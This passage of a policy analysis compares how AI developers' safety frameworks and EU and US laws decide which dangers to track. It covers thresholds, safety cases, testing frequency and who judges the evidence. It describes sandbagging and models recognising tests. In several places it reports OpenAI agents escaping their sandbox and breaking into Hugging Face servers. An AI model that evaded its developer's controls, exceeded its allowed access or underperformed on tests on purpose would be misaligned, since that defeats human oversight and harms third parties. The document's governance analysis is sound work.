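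The other document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on and can change. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and expressed "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September.

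That goal had a date and a measurable target, so readers could at least tell what would count as meeting it. Other goals were easier to meet. Anthropic had also set a goal of launching "moonshot" security research, and by 2 April it had launched the projects and marked the goal as complete. Launching projects doesn't in itself improve security, but Anthropic then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

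Anthropic made two small revisions to its policy in the fourteen months before version 3.0 and four in the five months after it. Most were clarifications, and the number of thresholds stayed at four. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

### OpenAI and the dangers nobody can measure

OpenAI's 2023 framework scored each of its four risk categories as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if every score was medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if every score was high or below. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz approved of the separate limits for release and further development, but warned that the thresholds needed a margin because people always get more out of a model after release than testers can demonstrate.

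The framework also assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to look for unknown dangers. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that it still exists.

By April 2025, when OpenAI divided dangerous capabilities into two groups, the open-ended search had become a narrower procedure. One group, the *Tracked Categories*, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. These have thresholds called High and Critical. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. At Critical, it must do the same during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

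OpenAI placed five more in *Research Categories*: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It promised to develop threat models and better measurements for these but set no thresholds. It also removed persuasion, one of the original four categories, from the framework and said it would address it through other rules.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. A capability has to meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it:

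- the risk is plausible
- OpenAI can measure the capability with tests that closely follow the potential for harm
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- the harm is "net new", so people couldn't have caused it as easily with the tools of 2021
- the harm would be instantaneous, or nobody could put it right afterwards

Under the second criterion, a capability that OpenAI considers plausible and catastrophic but can't yet measure doesn't restrict any release. There is a sensible case for this, because a threshold that nobody can test for will never trigger anything, and writing it down might give false comfort. Under a safety case, however, the inability to measure the danger would count against the developer, which would have to show that the danger was small or absent.

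The measurability criterion also excludes some dangerous capabilities because what makes them dangerous also makes them hard to measure. The better a model is at sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), the less evaluators can learn from tests, and the further sandbagging is from meeting the criterion. The same problem arises with undermining safeguards when the safeguard is a monitor that people also use for measurement.

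Of the eight capabilities, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards best describe the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and both were in the group without thresholds. OpenAI had recognised the danger more than a year earlier, but it had classified it as a research topic and had no rule for how bad the signs had to get before someone stopped a test.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had added a document for regulators in May, but OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation. The May document applies mainly to models OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

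*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, is the clearest sign of where safety policies are heading. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of misalignment incidents.

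Until now, under its older framework, OpenAI has had to protect a model during development only once the model reaches the Critical threshold. The guidelines would require documentation first, for every frontier run, whether or not the model is near any threshold. Such a rule could have required someone to explain the agents' unauthorised internet access in May before training continued.

OpenAI's safety guidelines were not yet a rule, and the company was still working on a framework to codify its practices. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody designed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards the company uses at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and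 protection against misuse after release.

In 2025, OpenAI narrowed its list of capabilities and required more evidence before adding to it. In 2026, after a danger outside the list had caused damage, it began developing a requirement that doesn't depend on the list.

### Google DeepMind's two tiers

Google DeepMind organises its policy around *critical capability levels* (CCLs), at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing about it. The levels cover misuse (such as help with weapons or cyberattacks), automated AI research and misalignment.

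In September 2026 Google added a second tier of capability levels. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+* that the company now tracks these lower levels beneath the critical ones for CBRN weapons and misalignment, and that it raised the recommended security level for three types of dangerous capability. The lower levels work somewhat like the buffer Karnofsky proposed.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) applies both tiers. For CBRN weapons, it describes the threat models, then assesses Gemini 4 Argon against the critical and tracked levels separately. It also considers outside testers' results and whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed.

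A second tier adds milder forms of dangers already on the list. To find other dangers, Google DeepMind relies on a broader assessment, added in a September 2025 revision, in which staff look systematically for risks and decide explicitly whether they are acceptable. The same revision created a critical level for harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations.

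The three companies have treated much the same danger differently. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation, and Anthropic had left persuasion out. All three had access to broadly the same research, so the disagreement shows how much a list depends on who writes it. A company that can revise its list can correct an omission, as Google DeepMind did, but it can just as easily delete an entry.

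### Can a company bind itself while its rivals don't?

The most serious criticism of flexible policies is that companies will loosen them when competition gets tougher. All three developers have reserved the right to do so. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment.

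Anthropic's promise to pause was also conditional. According to GovAI's history of what it calls an escape clause, in 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be firm.

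Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments". He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this hadn't happened yet, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

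The argument depends on how much a pause would increase the risk from other developers, which the policy doesn't estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's models carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and a less careful rival's carry 3 percent. If the two risks are independent, the total is just under 4 percent. A pause by Anthropic would cut this to 3 percent if the rival's risk stayed the same. It would make the world less safe only if the rival's risk rose above about 4 percent, perhaps because Anthropic's customers and researchers moved there. That could happen, but a company that profits from continuing has a financial incentive to believe it would.

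GovAI began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. It was most worried about Anthropic dropping the promise to pause, which makes the company more likely to release a model whose risk is unacceptable. Breaking an explicit promise would have caused a scandal, but Anthropic won't attract the same attention if it acknowledges high risk in a Risk Report and justifies the release anyway. However, GovAI had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. It also thought the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have been very expensive.

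GovAI saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. GovAI preferred the last option but thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. GovAI also said that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had.

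In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments and would now rely on arguments that it finds reasonable. He still gave the company credit for admitting this, which he considered better than breaking the commitments silently or changing them just before a release.

Anthropic's rewritten policy still includes some promises that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation the rewrite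 was about. In that case, Anthropic has promised nothing beyond its own minimum plans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can also encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

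GovAI feared that other companies would use version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own. The most visible changes at OpenAI and Google since February have been additions. However, OpenAI had a break-in to respond to, so these changes are weak evidence about Anthropic's influence.

Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Since April the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it sees fit. The pause supports the case for flexibility, because Anthropic acted without first settling whether a disputed threshold had been crossed. But a voluntary pause has no published condition for ending it, and the company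 can lift it whenever it chooses.

### How often to test

Every policy has to say when a developer must test again. Early policies relied on *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would test at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic chose every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would run six rounds of tests, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two.

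Testing a model more often makes it less likely to become dangerous between rounds, but Anthropic had found that frequent rounds left its staff too little time to improve the tests. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI tried to test both often and well by combining automated tests that it could run frequently with slower investigations by experts, who would check that the automated tests were measuring the right thing. This is reasonable as long as the experts find problems before OpenAI uses the automated scores to justify a release.

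Risk Reports involve the same tradeoff between thoroughness and timeliness, on a larger scale. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it will roughly triple between two reports published six months apart. In July 2026 Anthropic gave slightly more priority to thoroughness by allowing each report to describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication.

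Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days from that judgement to publish the analysis. A model could do a lot of work inside the company in that time, and also before Anthropic makes the judgement.

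### Who judges the argument?

When a policy replaces a pass mark with an argument, someone has to decide whether the argument is good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make that decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

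In both companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough are also responsible for the business. Anthropic has several checks on them. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company can't use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. Once a year an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. At least 200 employees must also receive the complete Risk Report. Until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance received it, but Anthropic narrowed access because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive.

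Anthropic must commission an outside review of its conclusions only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits so much that a reader couldn't judge those conclusions. The ability to help design a new biological weapon wouldn't trigger a review by itself, however heavily Anthropic redacted the report. Since April the trust has been able to demand a review even when these conditions aren't met, and it approves the choice of reviewer. This partly answers GovAI's complaint that the company assesses its own work.

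The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and their organisation's survival shouldn't depend on work from AI companies. They see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with the report's main claims and their view on whether the redactions were justified. Reviewers can't stop a release, even if they find the argument inadequate.

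Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an article for the AI Futures Project, that giving outside auditors that power wouldn't solve the problem either. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement without clear principles while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects that they would end up giving dangerous work a stamp of approval. Because nobody can specify what a good case looks like, they might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

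The article suggests cruder rules for now, such as forbidding companies to use any model for AI research until it is six months old. Anyone with access to the company's records could check compliance by comparing dates. Such a rule would delay safe and dangerous models alike, but no one would have to judge an argument to apply it. Westover also objects that waiting for a dangerous release may leave the decision too late. OpenAI's guidelines would partly address this objection because they call for the documentation while a model is still in training.

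Anthropic has also voluntarily begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei proposed this arrangement for the whole industry in the autumn of 2026. Evaluators who can follow the work day by day don't have to rely on a finished report and may notice what it leaves out. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision.

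## What can a regulator require and enforce?

A company's chief executive can decide whether a safety argument is good enough, but a regulator may have to defend its own judgement in court against a company that knows far more about the model.

A fixed checklist is easier to enforce. If the law names a test and a pass mark, an inspector needs only the score. But companies would have to keep running the test after models became too capable for it to be informative, and they would have no duty to address a new danger until legislators amended the law. A duty to investigate covers whatever the company finds, so it doesn't go out of date in the same way. But it is hard for a regulator to judge whether the company looked hard enough, because most of the evidence is on the company's own servers and a careless search can report no dangers just as a thorough one can.

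Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have combined fixed checklists with empirical risk assessment. Their rules differ in what they fix and who can change it later.

### The EU's list and its open search

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to such models, including risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives them one way to show that they comply. Bengio helped lead the drafting. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed after the Code came out in July 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

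Measure 2.1 of the Code requires an open search, which has three steps:

1. The company compiles a list of risks that its model could pose, starting from the broad types of harm in the Act. It has to consider outside research, what it knows about this model and similar ones, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
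2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks that stem from the model.

The same measure requires the company to include four risks from a fixed list in Appendix 1.4: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A company can argue that any other danger doesn't apply to its model, but it has to assess these four whatever its own search finds. The four threat models in Anthropic's policy are also a minimum, but Anthropic can delete them.

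Measure 2.2 then requires the company to write scenarios for each risk, but lets it choose how many and how detailed they are. Because the company identifies the risk before it writes the scenarios, difficulty imagining one is not a reason to drop the risk, whereas it was under Meta's 2025 policy.

Next the company tests the model, estimates each risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria and risk tiers it has set and justified itself. It also has to estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. If a risk isn't acceptable, the company adds safeguards and starts again from the search for risks. At a minimum, it has to complete this whole process before it puts a model on the market, with lighter tests at other points in the model's life.

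The company also has to keep its framework up to date by reviewing it every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate, such as a near miss involving a similar model at another company. The early trigger matters more than the annual date, because time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year at the rate METR recently estimated. For each update, the company records what it changed and why, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

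There is little enforcement to judge yet. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine these companies until 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office will probably find it easier to act against a company that skips one of the four listed risks than against one that searches badly for risks, because in the second case it would have to show that a competent search would have gone further.

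The Code also has a gap for research models. The full assessment is due before a model goes on the market, so a model that its developer never intends to release, like the one behind most of the July attack, might never need one.

### Which risks should be compulsory?

A March 2025 draft of the Code made assessment optional for some risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, but kept it compulsory for help with weapons and loss of control. That month, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission to object. They argued that the Act covers fundamental rights and democracy, and that a code of practice can't narrow what legislators have agreed.

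The final Code only partly answers them. Companies have to consider fundamental rights in the open search, but discrimination isn't among the four compulsory risks. A company can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, and the AI Office would then have to dispute that conclusion. There is a case for this arrangement, because other EU laws already deal with discrimination. Discrimination also tends to build up over many small decisions, which makes it hard to catch by testing one model before release.

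Hugging Face made a related complaint during the drafting, that the Code gave too much weight to speculative risks. Both objections would have shifted attention toward harms that people can already document. A poorly chosen compulsory entry wastes staff time at every company that signs, which is especially hard on small developers. But critics often called loss of control speculative in 2025, and a year later agents that had escaped OpenAI's controls were inside Hugging Face's servers. The break-in shows how quickly a speculative danger can become a real incident, though it doesn't show that loss of control will ever be catastrophic. That speed is a reason to let the compulsory list include some dangers before they have harmed anyone.

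### California fixes the harms and companies set the thresholds

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

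- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

A hundred separate incidents that each injured 40 people would harm 4,000 people without meeting this definition. Mass persuasion wouldn't meet it either, unless it led to one of the listed events.

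The law leaves almost everything else to the developers. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets thresholds, tests models and applies safeguards. If it doesn't, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of any such developer's annual revenue.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late. Under SB 53, a company that had promised a fixed date could be penalized for such a delay, but one that had promised to test "regularly" probably couldn't. Public pressure partly offsets this, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about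 catastrophic risk.

Each company can therefore change its own thresholds, but only the legislature can change the list of harms. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The law does not require anyone to review its definition of catastrophic risk.

On a narrow reading of the wording, hundreds of agents could escape a sandbox and attack another company, as in the July break-in, without creating any duty to report it. Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days. Loss of control and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the break-in was nowhere near that scale. The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around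 controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents exploited software flaws and took control of a shared service, and lawyers could dispute whether that was deception.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft didn't require actual harm for an event to count as an incident, so it would have been easier to apply to the break-in, but it left out deception.

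*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify whether companies follow their frameworks. The group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that standard to tests and safeguards that nobody had specified in advance, but companies would have had trouble predicting its rulings. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report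 an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. As in California, the law defines the harms and companies set their own thresholds.

### Three federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

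The bills differ most in who decides what counts as safe. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would require models to meet government standards, and federal evaluators inside the companies would test them before internal use and before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

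The table sets these proposals beside the rules already in place. For FRONTIER, it uses the version that Trahan published in July and has since revised:

| Rule | What the law or Code fixes | What it leaves open | Who can reopen the fixed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Four risks to assess | Other risks, scenarios, tiers and most tests | The AI Office, by having the Code revised |
| SB 53 | Kinds and size of harm | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | California's legislature |
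| RAISE Act | Kinds and size of harm | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | New York's legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | Kinds and size of harm | Thresholds, within minimum requirements from the regulator | Congress |
| MONITOR Act | The need for approval before release | Whether a particular model should get approval | Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | The need to meet federal standards | What the standards contain | Congress, though the government can change the standards itself |

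The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office shows how a list of harms can limit a regulator's strongest power. The July bill it summarizes defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding that such a risk was present or impending. A severe danger that didn't arise through one of the routes listed in the definition wouldn't justify an order. The regulator could also reduce the number of companies the law covered, by raising the thresholds for size and computing power, but couldn't increase it.

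Anthropic has promoted an even shorter list. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Chemical and nuclear weapons aren't on the list. Anthropic therefore prefers open-ended argument when it assesses its own models, but a closed list of grounds on which the government can block them. A company can hold both views honestly if it worries about officials acting arbitrarily, but the combination also suits its business.

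Other groups want the government to write the list. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked for binding standards set by the government instead of by AI companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels like those for nuclear facilities, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. It argues that without a common scale, regulators can't set requirements and examiners have nothing to enforce. The agencies would publish the scale within six months and test it against real incidents. That would help, though the scale would start with three familiar categories.

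Events can prompt lawmakers to expand a checklist before it becomes law. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models. Amending a statute is much harder than amending a bill, so Congress may take far longer to address a danger that appears a year after it votes.

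The SAFE AI Act would avoid part of this problem by regulating the speed of development. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Such limits would slow unlisted dangers along with listed ones. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow 32-fold in that period.

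The sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the bill's text. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Standards that an agency can rewrite would be easier to update than SB 53's definitions, although a later administration could also weaken them.

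### What a company does with legal categories

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet the baseline requirements of both California's SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework uses the Code's four categories of risk. It uses the same figures for severe harm as SB 53, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and its definition of loss of control includes SB 53's list of crimes.

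OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list a year earlier, but the new document covers harmful manipulation because the Code requires it. The document sets three tiers of capability for each of the other three categories and none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and estimates probability and severity only for the other three. It argues that monitoring after release works better against influence campaigns than testing beforehand. That is plausible, since a campaign depends on how people use a model over weeks or months. However, without tiers there is no level of manipulative ability at which OpenAI has to strengthen its safeguards.

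Some legal headings are broader than the assessments under them. The weapons category includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but its upper two tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that nuclear weapons need scarce materials and that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. The top tier for cyberattacks closely follows OpenAI's existing Critical threshold. The tiers for loss of control are exploratory, except where they deal with AI self-improvement.

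A company can name the right category of risk and still miss the danger, as happened with loss of control. Two months before the break-in, OpenAI had included the risk of a model evading its developer's control in its framework. But the framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

The framework also gives some evidence of how the Code's open search works in practice. The process OpenAI describes draws on its own research, outside experts and governments, and ends with the same four categories that the Code makes compulsory. These may be the only systemic risks its models pose, but OpenAI also has little reason to add a fifth, because it would then have to assess and report on it. One company's public summary isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the reports that go to the AI Office may contain more.

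OpenAI's legal staff decide which updates to this document are necessary and oversee them. That makes sense for a compliance document, but a lawyer checking whether the law requires a category may never ask whether an unlisted danger is real. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, so the legal categories haven't replaced its own. The legal categories have strongly influenced OpenAI's headings and definitions, but have had much less effect on what it measures.

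### How much evidence should a rule need?

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on weak evidence may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may cause harm before they act.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote with lead writer Scott Singer, presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. The law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose evidence, because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies check what the companies report. That evidence can later inform stricter laws. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which drew on historical analysis, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research. Accepting evidence beyond empirical research matters for dangers that haven't yet hurt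 anyone.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence biases regulation. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. Harms that are measurable and have happened before are easier to study, so a high standard favours action on those and delays action on diffuse or unprecedented ones. The paper compares demands for more proof with how tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years. It recommends starting with regulation that produces evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and giving outsiders access, since these measures are useful even if the danger turns out to be small.

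A rough calculation supports part of their argument. A rule that costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a $100 billion disaster pays for itself if the yearly chance would otherwise exceed 2 percent. A legislature that waits until it thinks a disaster is more likely than not would wait far too long. The evidence required should depend on what the rule costs, so a duty to report incidents should need much less evidence than a ban.

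Critics of rules based on speculative risks have a point, because almost anyone can defend a guess that a danger has a 2 percent chance of being real. If such a guess were enough to justify a rule, regulators would soon be enforcing dozens of rules against dangers that don't exist, and would have fewer staff to deal with documented harms. Bad rules can also be hard to remove once companies have built compliance departments around them. The argument for acting early is therefore strongest for measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and likely to produce information about the risk.

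The EU Code provides more scope for acting under uncertainty. Its signatories recognise the precautionary principle where poor data prevent a complete assessment, and agree to extrapolate from current trends when looking for risks. This at least prevents a company from ignoring a danger just because today's models don't show it.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a closed list, which limits the law's value as a source of evidence. The risk assessments and incident reports it requires concern the risks on that list, so California will learn most about dangers that legislators had already thought of. If the state then uses those reports to decide what to regulate next, it will tend to focus on the same dangers. Ziosi and her co-authors recognise that the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and that it will need to respond to the automation of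 AI research.

### Keeping a legal list from going stale

The simplest remedy is to revise the list on a schedule. If a new danger is equally likely to appear at any time of year, an annual review leaves it off the list for six months on average, plus the time it takes to draft the change. A review also achieves little if it covers the wrong part of the law, as California's does.

An agency could update a checklist faster than a legislature could. Under American drug law, for example, officials can temporarily place a new drug on the controlled list while they study it. An AI regulator could similarly add a danger to the checklist for a year, after which the entry would lapse unless the legislature confirmed it. Companies would have a definite rule to follow, and officials couldn't expand their own powers indefinitely. But officials might also add entries in response to headlines.

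A duty to report unlisted findings would address the delay more directly. The rule could require a company to tell the regulator whenever a model got around a security control in a way its staff hadn't predicted, even if nobody was hurt. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the message board its responders saw in June 2026, about two weeks before the attack. The definition of a reportable finding has to be fairly narrow, because an AI company produces far more oddities than a regulator could review. Anthropic's search for break-ins flagged millions of transcripts for closer review.

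Such a duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since a company that doesn't look has nothing to report. The EU Code partly addresses this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Its drafters also recognised that companies may lose or overwrite important information before they notice an incident, so they want companies to keep track of that information from the start. Anthropic had no such record when it discovered the gap in its biology filter.

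Regulators can also learn about risks from employees. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from their company. But the danger has to come from a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, unless the company has also broken the law. An engineer who discovers a danger outside the definition's three routes has less protection, even though a regulator most needs to hear from that engineer. Legislators could extend the protection without rewriting the rest of the statute.

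### Government testers

Government testers can follow up on an unexpected result without waiting for a company to decide it matters. They can also compare companies, which a single developer's staff can't do. This makes them useful for an open-ended search, but only if there are enough of them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that mandatory testing constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. If the agency can't keep up with releases, it must either delay safe models or let some through with a superficial check. But the institute also points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. If each developer had six models a year that needed testing, and each model took one team a month,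 the agency would need three teams. Testing internal models as well, as the SAFE AI Act would require, could multiply that number, and the agency would be competing with AI companies for the same experts.

MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private organisations instead. Private assessors can hire quickly and pay more, but a company that chooses its own assessor can choose a lenient one. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but evaluators would still have an incentive to please companies that might hire them again. Trahan's July bill would have had the Government Accountability Office report annually on whether assessors were still independent. The White House has acted ahead of Congress, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

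Neither kind of tester escapes the technical problems that companies face. A model that recognises Anthropic's tests may well recognise CAISI's.

### Who has to prove what?

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is for frontier AI. For example, test results for Anthropic's models in early 2026 didn't settle whether their biological risk was low or high. Models like these could go on sale without extra protection if the government had to prove they were dangerous, but if the company had to prove they were safe, it would have to add safeguards or keep them off the market.

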